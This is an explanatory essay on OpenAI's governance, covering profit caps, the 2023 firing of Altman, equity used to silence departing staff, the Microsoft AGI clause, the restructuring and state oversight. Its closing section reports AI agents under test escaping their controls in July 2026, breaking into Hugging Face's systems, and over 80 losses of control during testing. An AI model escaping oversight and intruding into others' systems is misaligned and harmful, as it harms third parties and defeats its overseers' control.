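OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gave the final say over its business to the board of a charity. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and it defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations could not pay for the computing power needed to build AGI. They needed investors, but they did not want investors to steer the organisation towards profit once the technology became valuable. They therefore limited investors' control and their returns.

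### The capped-profit company

In March 2019, OpenAI announced that most of its staff now worked for a for-profit partnership controlled by the nonprofit's board (OpenAI, 2019). Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the partnership, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, such as payouts. Investors and employees signed an agreement that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. OpenAI later warned investors that they could lose all their money and that the company might never make a profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, quotes OpenAI's website as advising them to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation". An investor who had accepted these terms would have had trouble suing a board that gave up profit for safety.

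First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. In TechCrunch's example, an investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If the stake earned $1.5 billion, the remaining $500 million would go to the nonprofit.

OpenAI negotiated a separate cap on returns with each investor and expected later caps to be lower. Microsoft, which invested its first $1 billion in July 2019, was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019). Its cap came up in 2026 at the trial of early donor Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that Microsoft had targeted a return of $92 billion on about $13 billion, or seven times its investment.

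In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate that "binding legal commitments" capped these profits. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, economists, former OpenAI employees and others, quotes the testimony. But the parties could change the commitments by agreement, and they had already agreed to do so. *Non-profit motives*, a magazine article, reported that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, and according to GeekWire a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board mentions the same increase. At that rate a cap doubles in less than four years. If OpenAI's value grew more slowly, the caps would become harder to reach each year and the nonprofit might never collect the excess.

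David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said that under the 2023 terms OpenAI had to earn $275 billion to satisfy every capped claim (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). The nonprofit's own claim was $6.08 billion of that, and it would also receive whatever was left over.

In October 2025 OpenAI abolished the caps on investors' returns and turned the for-profit into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received roughly 27%, and employees and other investors received the remaining 47%. The foundation also holds a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

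The table estimates what the nonprofit would have received under each arrangement. It assumes that capped claims shared the money in proportion until all were paid, and it leaves out inflation adjustments, investors who joined after 2023 and the warrant.

| Total paid out by OpenAI | Nonprofit's part, 2023 caps | After four 20% rises | With a 26% stake and no caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $275 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion | $72 billion |
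| $500 billion | $231 billion | $11 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | $442 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $9.4 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The new shares are worth more to the nonprofit than the old profit caps if OpenAI does only moderately well. Under the original 2023 caps, the nonprofit would have done better than with the shares once payouts passed about $360 billion. After four increases in the caps, that threshold would have been about $750 billion. The caps were meant for the outcomes in the bottom row of the table. In 2019 OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff.

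Altman gave a different reason for dropping the caps. In a letter published that May (OpenAI, 2025), he wrote that the caps had made sense when one AGI developer seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". If competition holds profits down, the outcome in the bottom row is unlikely and the nonprofit gave up little. But the caps would also have cost investors little in that case, so the argument doesn't explain why investors were keen to remove them.

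### The board dismisses Sam Altman

The other protection was the nonprofit board's control of the company. The board could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote, and no shareholders could reverse the decision. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars without getting a seat on the board. Altman cited the board's power over him as a reason to trust the company, telling Bloomberg in June 2023, "The board can fire me, I think that's important."

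On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Greg Brockman, the company's president, left with him. Tasha McCauley, one of the four, later testified that the board was worried about lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to Piedmont Exedra. Helen Toner, another of the four, cited "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause, Newsday reported.

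When the board dismissed Altman, the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, but the buyers had not yet sent any money. Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023) relayed the news that the sale was in doubt, and Fortune (2023) called it "as good as dead" unless Altman came back.

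Within 24 hours, Microsoft had finished the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and much of the workforce, according to The American Bazaar. It offered to hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them and to match their pay. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman but now said he regretted it. He held about $4 billion in vested shares, according to documents from the lawsuit, so his vote had gone against his financial interest.

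An engineer who had planned to sell $2 million of shares that December, for example, would probably be able to sell them if Altman returned. If he didn't, the sale would probably collapse and the shares might become worthless. Signing the letter carried little risk, because Microsoft had offered to employ the staff if they carried out their threat to leave. The board would then still control OpenAI, but little of the organisation would remain. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and changed the directors' view of how best to pursue the mission.

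Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had voted against him resigned. The Information reported that the share sale soon resumed. The sale closed in February 2024 and valued the company at $80 billion, nearly three times its valuation a year earlier.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, denied having demanded Altman's return, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He testified that he wanted to keep the team together ("We wanted to hang on to the band"), according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. He did influence the choice of new directors, objecting to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors and suggesting Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board in 2024. Nadella said OpenAI could have ignored his advice, but the board had little reason to ignore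 it after learning how much it depended on Microsoft.

In *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, Guest and Meaker (2023) asked the philosopher Toby Ord about Altman's remark on the board. "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," Ord replied. OpenAI's directors did have the legal power to fire Altman, and they used it. Unlike the Ben & Jerry's directors, they could choose their own chief executive, but they had no replacement for the staff or for Microsoft's computers. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

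According to the Harvard Law Review chapter, OpenAI's structure guarded against the wrong people. It kept ordinary shareholders out of decisions but gave equity to employees and to Microsoft, whose labour and computing power OpenAI could not replace. These "superstakeholders", in the chapter's term, have a shareholder's interest in profit and can also halt the company's work.

Money may not explain all 700 signatures. The board gave the staff hardly any explanation, and Nadella said he could not get a clear answer from it either. Many employees admired Altman, and some probably thought the directors were destroying a company that was doing good work. If the board had made a detailed public case and chosen a successor the staff respected, fewer employees might have signed, even under the same financial pressure.

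The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board and reported in March 2024. It found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the decision (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Because the directors were not trying to stop a dangerous model, the crisis does not show how staff would react to a dismissal over a specific hazard. They might be more sympathetic to the directors, or they might have even more money at stake.

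Despite this finding, the dispute was still relevant to safety. OpenAI's directors worked part-time and relied on the chief executive to tell them what the company was building and how it had tested it. If they could not believe him, they could not judge whether a model was safe to release.

### Equity as a hostage

When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, the employees' shares worked like a hostage for his job. The staff stood to lose a great deal if the board kept him out, so they had a strong motive to prevent it. Nobody appears to have planned this. Startups pay staff in shares because they are short of cash, and the effect on the board's power was incidental.

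OpenAI had also deliberately used shares as a hostage. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or risk losing their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth.

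Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. The company dropped the provision and released most former employees from their promises to stay silent, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

The threat could keep former employees quiet even though OpenAI never carried it out. A former employee with $2 million in shares who noticed a broken safety promise would speak up only if doing so seemed worth risking that money. Most people in that position would keep quiet, so OpenAI would have no reason to act on the threat. Former staff are among the few people who can tell whether a developer ran the tests it said it would, so the agreements lowered q, the chance that someone catches and punishes a breach, for all of OpenAI's safety promises at once.

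OpenAI was also a bad choice to hold this hostage, because it had a reason to keep it. Cancelling some shares increases the value of the rest, so a company that can cancel them gains by finding fault with people who leave. Williamson recommended sending the less attractive princess as a hostage to avoid this problem, since her captor would be less tempted to keep her.

Equity could instead reward safety. The Harvard chapter suggests giving employees more shares at the end of a three-year period if the company has met its safety goals, and fewer if it has not. It notes that safety is hard to measure, that whoever measures it would control employees' pay, and that some dangers take longer than three years to appear. The chapter also suggests an arrangement that resembles a posted bond. A startup would borrow at a low interest rate from lenders who care about its mission, and the debt would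 convert into shares if the founders abandoned that mission. The conversion would dilute existing shareholders, including staff, which would give them a reason to oppose abandoning the mission. It is difficult to find enough lenders who will accept a low return, and no AI developer has borrowed the sums it needs this way.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft added another protection by excluding AGI from Microsoft's licence, which from 2019 covered some of OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technology. OpenAI's board would determine when the company had attained AGI, according to an OpenAI web page quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained*. Altman told the Senate that AGI was reserved for the nonprofit to govern. If the board declared a model to be AGI, the nonprofit could decide who would use it and would not have to share it with Microsoft,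 OpenAI's largest investor.

The clause gave OpenAI leverage even if it never declared AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare it prematurely to escape its obligations. But the contract was private, and later reports suggest that the clause was already weaker than it looked. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report that under the 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A profit figure is easier to check than whether a machine outperforms humans at most work. But a system could become dangerous long before it could make that much money, and Microsoft would keep its rights in the meantime. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer went further and said the 2023 agreement had given Microsoft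 access to AGI itself.

By 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, and it gave up part of the AGI clause in exchange. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published on 28 October, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 whether or not OpenAI reached AGI. A verified declaration would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end on verification or in 2030, whichever came first.

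An independent panel could have been an improvement, since both companies had a financial stake in the answer. But the companies did not reveal who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. So outsiders could not have told whether it was independent.

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new investment and a partnership with Amazon, one of Microsoft's main rivals in cloud computing. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that their own agreement still stood (OpenAI, 2026). They said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it had not changed.

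Two months later the companies removed the clause. Under the amended agreement, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, and Willison both read the phrase about technology progress as the end of the AGI clause.

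The bargain was mainly about cloud sales and revenue rather than AGI. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon, and Microsoft thought this might breach their contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. OpenAI got the freedom to use any cloud provider and a limit on what it would pay Microsoft. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* reported that the limit could save OpenAI $97 billion by 2030. Microsoft no longer had to share its revenue from reselling OpenAI's models, and a declaration of AGI could no longer cut off its income.

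February's joint statement had been accurate. It described the contract as it stood, and neither company had promised to keep it that way.

### Why a contract between two parties was not enough

The parties to a contract can change it whenever they both agree to. A term that also protects outsiders will therefore last only while at least one party would rather keep it than accept what the other offers to remove it.

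Some invented figures show how this can go wrong. Suppose the AGI clause was worth $5 billion to OpenAI as a bargaining tool and cost Microsoft $20 billion in expected lost rights. Suppose it was also worth $50 billion to the public, because it kept a powerful technology under a charity's control. If Microsoft offers OpenAI $12 billion in better terms to delete the clause, OpenAI gains $7 billion and Microsoft gains $8 billion. The public loses $50 billion, but the two companies don't need its consent. If someone acting for the public had held a veto, Microsoft could not have covered the public's loss and still gained from the deal.

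OpenAI's nonprofit was supposed to enforce the clause. It had a duty to put humanity first, and it controlled the company that signed the contract. But by 2026, nearly all its directors also sat on the company's board, where they had to consider whether OpenAI could sell through Amazon. They may have judged that a stronger company would serve the mission better than the clause did. No outsider had the right to see their reasoning or to object before the change took effect.

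The public probably lost more in October 2025 than in April 2026. The October agreement let Microsoft keep using OpenAI's models after AGI, whereas by April the clause mainly affected exclusivity, research methods and payments. Ending the exclusive licence early may have helped customers, who can now buy OpenAI's models from several cloud providers.

The same weakness affected the caps and the rule that put the mission first. Not for Private Gain pointed out in a follow-up letter that OpenAI had created its duty to the mission by contract, in the for-profit company's operating agreement. The nonprofit could agree to replace that document, and it did so in 2025 with Microsoft's consent, after negotiations with two state attorneys general. The attorneys general could object on the public's behalf because OpenAI was a charity.

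### Investors who paid for the change

By 2024 OpenAI had also signed agreements that penalised it for keeping its original structure. It raised $6.6 billion that October, in what Fortune (2024) called the largest venture capital round in history. The investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In a court filing quoted in the open letter, OpenAI said investors had insisted on being able to withdraw their money with interest, or being freed from funding commitments, if it failed to "simplify its capital structure".

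The next round, in March 2025, was for up to $40 billion, most of it from the Japanese investment company SoftBank. SoftBank said its commitment could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by 31 December 2025. *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, a news article, put the possible reduction at up to $10 billion. That figure probably leaves out the $10 billion of the round that SoftBank planned to pass on to other investors.

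| Funding round | Size | Deadline to restructure | Penalty for missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | October 2026 | Investors could reclaim their money with interest |
| March 2025 | up to $40 billion | 31 December 2025 | $10 billion to $20 billion less from SoftBank |

These terms worked like posted bonds, except that they secured a promise to undo an earlier promise. They were much better designed than the commitments they helped to remove, because anyone could check whether OpenAI had restructured by the deadline, and the investors had the right and a strong motive to act if it hadn't. The funding terms therefore had a q close to 1. The promise to put the mission ahead of profit had a far lower q, because a court would have had to decide what the mission required, and few people had standing to sue.

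A director who wanted to keep the caps in late 2025 faced a definite, near-term penalty of roughly $17 billion to $27 billion at a company that was losing billions of dollars a year. Keeping them might have earned the nonprofit hundreds of billions more if OpenAI became enormously profitable, but that gain was uncertain and far away.

The deadline also gave Microsoft more bargaining power, because OpenAI needed its approval to restructure and stood to lose SoftBank's money if the deadline passed. Microsoft approved the plan two months before the deadline, after securing a 27% stake, rights to OpenAI's models after AGI and a promise that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. It also made concessions, including giving up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025) judged the two companies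 the clear winners and doubted that the public would keep the power it had under the old nonprofit.

### The case for restructuring

OpenAI argues that it could not have pursued its mission on the old terms. It had raised $137 million in cash donations, but OpenAI (2024) says it estimated in 2019 that building AGI would take about $10 billion. By 2025 Altman was writing of hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps trillions. Sutskever, testifying at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, compared the difference that funding makes to that between an ant and a cat. OpenAI said that investors wanted to back it but, at this scale, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Its rivals already offered ordinary shares, and OpenAI (2025) told the court in Musk's case that becoming a public benefit corporation would help it compete for capital and staff.

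The caps do become hard to set at that scale, because OpenAI would have struggled to offer investors an attractive return and still leave the nonprofit a realistic chance of receiving the excess. Each new investor's claim had to be paid before the nonprofit received the remainder. If OpenAI had raised another $300 billion with a cap of five times the investment, which is lower than Microsoft's, the nonprofit would have had to wait until investors had received another $1.5 trillion. A cap of 1.5 times would have left more for the nonprofit, but few investors would risk losing everything for a gain of at most 50%.

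Not for Private Gain replied that the structure was meant to put OpenAI at a disadvantage. A company that promises to put safety before profit will sometimes lose money and staff, and OpenAI accepted this in 2019. Its mission is for AGI to benefit humanity, whoever builds it, and its founding charter commits it to help a safety-conscious rival that gets close to building AGI first. Falling behind would therefore damage the mission only if OpenAI was likely to handle AGI better than the companies ahead of it. The letter argued that OpenAI's nonprofit status was the main reason to believe it would.

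OpenAI's funding record does not show whether it had to remove its caps on investors' returns to raise more money. Microsoft accepted a cap when it invested $13 billion. The $6.6 billion round also closed while the caps were in force, but only because those investors expected them to be removed. OpenAI never publicly tested whether it could raise $40 billion with a lower cap on new investors and no promise to restructure.

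The record is clearer on nonprofit control. In December 2024 OpenAI planned to let the new corporation run the business and leave the nonprofit to do charitable work in areas such as health and education. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and the nonprofit kept the power to appoint and replace the company's directors. SoftBank still paid in full in December 2025. The investors had insisted on an end to the caps, but they were willing to put in tens of billions of dollars with the nonprofit's board still in charge.

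## State attorneys general and OpenAI's charitable purpose

OpenAI and its investors could agree between themselves to drop the profit caps, but they could not remove the charity from control of the business in the same way, because public officials can enforce a charity's promises. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could both have challenged the restructuring in court.

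### Who can enforce a charity's promise

The law binds a charity's assets to its purpose, so its directors cannot vote to share out its money or spend it on something else. California treats everything a charitable nonprofit owns as property in a charitable trust, and the state attorney general must ensure that it is used for its intended purpose, as the San Francisco Foundation, a grantmaking charity, explained in a petition against OpenAI.

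If the directors break this rule, few private parties can sue them. A charity has no shareholders, its beneficiaries are often too numerous or too vaguely defined to bring a case, and donors usually have no say over a gift once they have made it. Courts limit who has standing to sue partly so that charities don't spend their money defending lawsuits from people who dislike how they are run. In 2006 Pennsylvania's highest court refused to let the alumni association of the Milton Hershey School, a boarding school for poor children, enforce the trust that funds the school.

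The attorney general acts for the charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). But only voters in Delaware, a state of about a million people, can vote out its attorney general, Kathy Jennings. The chance that someone catches and punishes a breach, q in the test for promises, depends heavily on what one or two such offices notice and choose to pursue.

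### The Hershey sale

A well-known intervention four years earlier involved the same school's trust. Milton Hershey had given the trust control of his chocolate company, and by 2002 it held about 31% of the shares and 77% of the votes. More than half of the trust's wealth was in this stock. That July the trustees announced that they would sell the controlling stake, which would spread the trust's risk and bring in a high price.

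Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the trustees from selling the Hershey company. He argued that a sale could harm the town of Hershey, where the company was a major employer. The trustees said his own office had earlier urged them to diversify. A judge granted a preliminary injunction about six weeks after the announcement, and the trustees then turned down a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley.

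In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff used the company's share price to estimate what this cost. The price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the sale and fell to $65 after the trustees abandoned it. After adjusting for movements in the wider market, Klick and Sitkoff put the rise at over 25% and the fall at nearly 12%. They concluded that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth and cost the trust roughly $850 million.

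The estimate counts only shareholders. A buyer might have offered a high price partly because it planned to close local plants, and then some of the $2.7 billion would have come out of workers' pockets. But the trust existed for the school's children, and Fisher protected the town's workers at the children's expense. Many of the workers could vote for governor that November. (He lost.)

One official stopped a multibillion-dollar deal within weeks, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a charity's promises enforced. But the case also shows that the official may act in the interests of people other than the charity's beneficiaries.

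### The price of not objecting

Jennings opened her review in October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to take its business out of the nonprofit's control. She hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. When OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, Jennings credited "engagement and prompting" by the two offices.

Bonta and Jennings later used charity law to press OpenAI about its products. After the deaths of young people who had used chatbots, the attorneys general told OpenAI's board in a letter quoted by MLex that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission".

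SoftBank's approaching year-end deadline strengthened the states' position, because even a lawsuit that OpenAI eventually won could have been ruinously slow. OpenAI had some leverage too, since both sides could have lost a great deal in court. In a letter to Bonta that May, OpenAI (2025) referred to disputes about how far his office's authority reached and whether Californian or Delaware law applied.

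OpenAI settled with California's attorney general by signing a memorandum on 27 October 2025. The next day, Delaware announced its own conditions for formally stating that it did not object.

### What OpenAI agreed to

The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) builds the nonprofit's control on a special class of shares in the new company, called Class N. The OpenAI Foundation holds them. The main terms are these:

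| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Company directors | The Foundation alone appoints them, and it can remove them |
| Vetoes | The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, merge, sell material assets or, with some exceptions, create other shares that vote on directors |
| Safety decisions | Company directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests |
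| Safety and Security Committee | This committee of the Foundation's board can halt a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it |
| Separate directors | The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board; within a year, at least one more Foundation director must also serve only on the Foundation's board |
| Notice to California | 21 days before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new company mission, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters outside the state |
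| Meetings with California | Senior company staff every quarter; Foundation directors twice a year |

Delaware's conditions address most of the same matters, including the committee's power to halt releases. Within a year, at least two directors, including the committee's chair, must serve only on the Foundation's board. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant governance changes.

The Class N shares give the Foundation far more power than the golden share in U.S. Steel gives the president, who can appoint one director. Selling more ordinary shares does not dilute that power. But the memorandum lets the Foundation's own board decide to give up the Class N shares. That would presumably count as a change of control, so California would get its 21 days' notice. Not For Private Gain also pointed out that the Foundation's right to dismiss company directors is not exclusive. This matters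 less because the Foundation would choose the replacements.

Bonta's right to notice is weaker than a veto, because if the Foundation proposed to give up control, he would have to persuade a judge to stop it. Twenty-one days is a short time to prepare such a case, given that Fisher's injunction came about six weeks after the Hershey announcement. But under the memorandum, the Foundation must pay for any experts Bonta hires to review the change, and the 21 days do not start until he has all the material facts.

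The committee has written power to stop a release, but its power over models that OpenAI has not released is less clear. It oversees development as well as deployment and can require other safeguards, so it could presumably order changes to an internal test if it knew about the test.

A concern for local jobs like Fisher's appears in the memorandum, whose first numbered term keeps both headquarters in California as long as this is compatible with the mission and the directors' duties. The preamble mentions jobs and tax revenue, and Bonta announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) that OpenAI would "remain right here in California". Delaware did not ask for a similar term. It is hard to see how keeping the headquarters in California benefits humanity as a whole. The concession probably placed little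 burden on the charity, since OpenAI was already based in San Francisco, but Bonta used some of his bargaining power to get it.

### What the states can do about a breach

California can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI accepted that court's jurisdiction, which removes one argument about where Bonta can sue. Bonta kept all his other legal powers, and his promise not to object depended on OpenAI having told him the truth. Neither side can end the memorandum alone.

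OpenAI and an attorney general can still agree to end their agreement, as OpenAI and Microsoft did with the AGI clause. Unlike Microsoft, an attorney general has a duty to the public, but a future one might take that duty less seriously, or be willing to release OpenAI in return for something else.

Delaware's attorney general can sue in the state's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law. Because OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, it would have trouble arguing that another state's law should apply. The attorney general can also ask the court to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers, but few people would believe a threat to do this to a company that hundreds of millions of people use.

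The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, so a state would have to ask a court for an order. Attorneys general can also generally ask courts to recover a charity's misused assets or replace its directors. Replacing the Foundation's directors would change who appoints the company's board, and such an order would not become weaker as OpenAI's profits grew.

Some of the terms are easy to police, such as who sits on which board, but it is harder to check whether a director thought only about the mission. Suppose the company's board has to decide, a month before selling shares to the public, whether to delay a model for more tests. A director who votes against the delay to protect the share price can say the tests would not have made the model any safer. The real motive would be hard to prove unless the director had revealed it, for example in an email.

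Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board at least tried to use that control when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. The failure of that attempt may have made later directors more cautious.

### Musk's lawsuit

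Elon Musk, who had donated $38 million to OpenAI, tried to enforce its charitable purpose himself. His *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) included claims of breach of charitable trust, antitrust violations and racketeering. Bonta was drawn into the case and filed a motion to dismiss, according to a list of filings published by Law360.

Two claims against OpenAI and its leaders reached the jury in 2026. Musk alleged that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had broken a charitable trust created by his donations and their dealings with him, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them break the trust. He wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure unwound (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

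The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers used an advisory jury, whose findings she was free to reject. The first question on the verdict form was whether Musk had sued in time. He filed in August 2024, and the trust claim had a three-year limit. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) describes each side's timeline. Musk said that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI replied that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019.

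On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot.

Musk's claim failed because he brought it too late, so neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. His lawyer, Steven Molo, said he would appeal. The judge, Gonzalez Rogers, suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact.

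Unlike most would-be enforcers, Musk could afford a long trial against one of the world's richest start-ups. His lawyers obtained documents and testimony that no outsider had seen. But he also owned a competing AI company, and Altman and Brockman testified that he had once demanded control of OpenAI for himself. An enforcer with such motives might have settled on terms that helped his own company more than the public.

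The verdict does not bind the states. California law gives the attorney general ten years to sue over a charitable trust, so Bonta could still act on events that were too old for Musk to sue over. But Bonta had agreed not to object to the restructuring. To challenge it now, he would probably have to show that OpenAI had misled him or broken its side of the agreement.

### The first year

A group of critics marked the memorandum's first anniversary with a website called *OpenAI Report Card*. They graded nonprofit control "Met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for a second separate director, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. He and Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, serve only on the Foundation's board. The Foundation's other nine directors also sit on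 the company's board.

Christiano's appointment clearly meets Delaware's condition. It meets California's less clearly, because that condition calls for "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and he was not a director when OpenAI signed, but the critics accept that he counts. His appointment may also be more useful than following the wording literally, since an existing director who merely left the company's board would have brought no new expertise.

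The nine shared directors must take yearly training on the duties they owe to each board. The report card gives an example of why training might not be enough. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares in Cerebras. The contract may have been good for OpenAI, but few of the Foundation's directors can judge such a deal without also being responsible for the company that signed it.

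The site gave OpenAI a worse grade for safety, alleging that it had removed references to safety from its mission and dissolved four safety teams over roughly two years. The first allegation does not by itself show a breach, because the memorandum protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and an organisation can word its mission differently elsewhere.

The critics also maintain that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly, but it contains no such explicit duty. It does give the Foundation the right to use the company's staff and technology free of charge, as far as it reasonably needs them for the mission. If the two disagree about how much that is, the Foundation's board decides. A handful of part-time directors cannot check every model themselves, but they can use this right to demand staff to do it.

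Before the trial ended in May, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI had asked Bonta to revisit the memorandum ahead of any public offering of shares, according to the Economic Security Project. He needed OpenAI's consent to rewrite it, but he could still use the powers he had kept, and events that summer gave him a reason to do so.

### California sues

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in September, and his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had served a subpoena on 30 September. Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that Delaware, which had approved the restructuring a year earlier,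 also served a subpoena.

On 16 November California Attorney General Bonta sued the Foundation and the company. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes two general laws. One bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights the public shares. Neither law is about charities, and the suit is not an action for breach of the memorandum.

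Bonta cites OpenAI's public statements as evidence of deception. He alleges that OpenAI assured people it was testing experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. He also accuses it of failing to follow its internal policies.

The memorandum would have given him less to work with. It settles who makes safety decisions but sets almost no standard for what they decide. The closest it comes to one is a promise that OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", which almost any effort would satisfy. The law on business practices carries penalties and requires no prior agreement. Florida had already sued OpenAI for deceptive practices without such an agreement, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation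 State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. By November at least eight states had lawsuits over ChatGPT's effects on its users.

Bonta's right to quarterly meetings does not seem to have kept him well informed either. He had to subpoena OpenAI, and he alleges that it responded with little more than public information and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI did tell his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though many of these incidents may have been minor. It had publicly disclosed 27 of them, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

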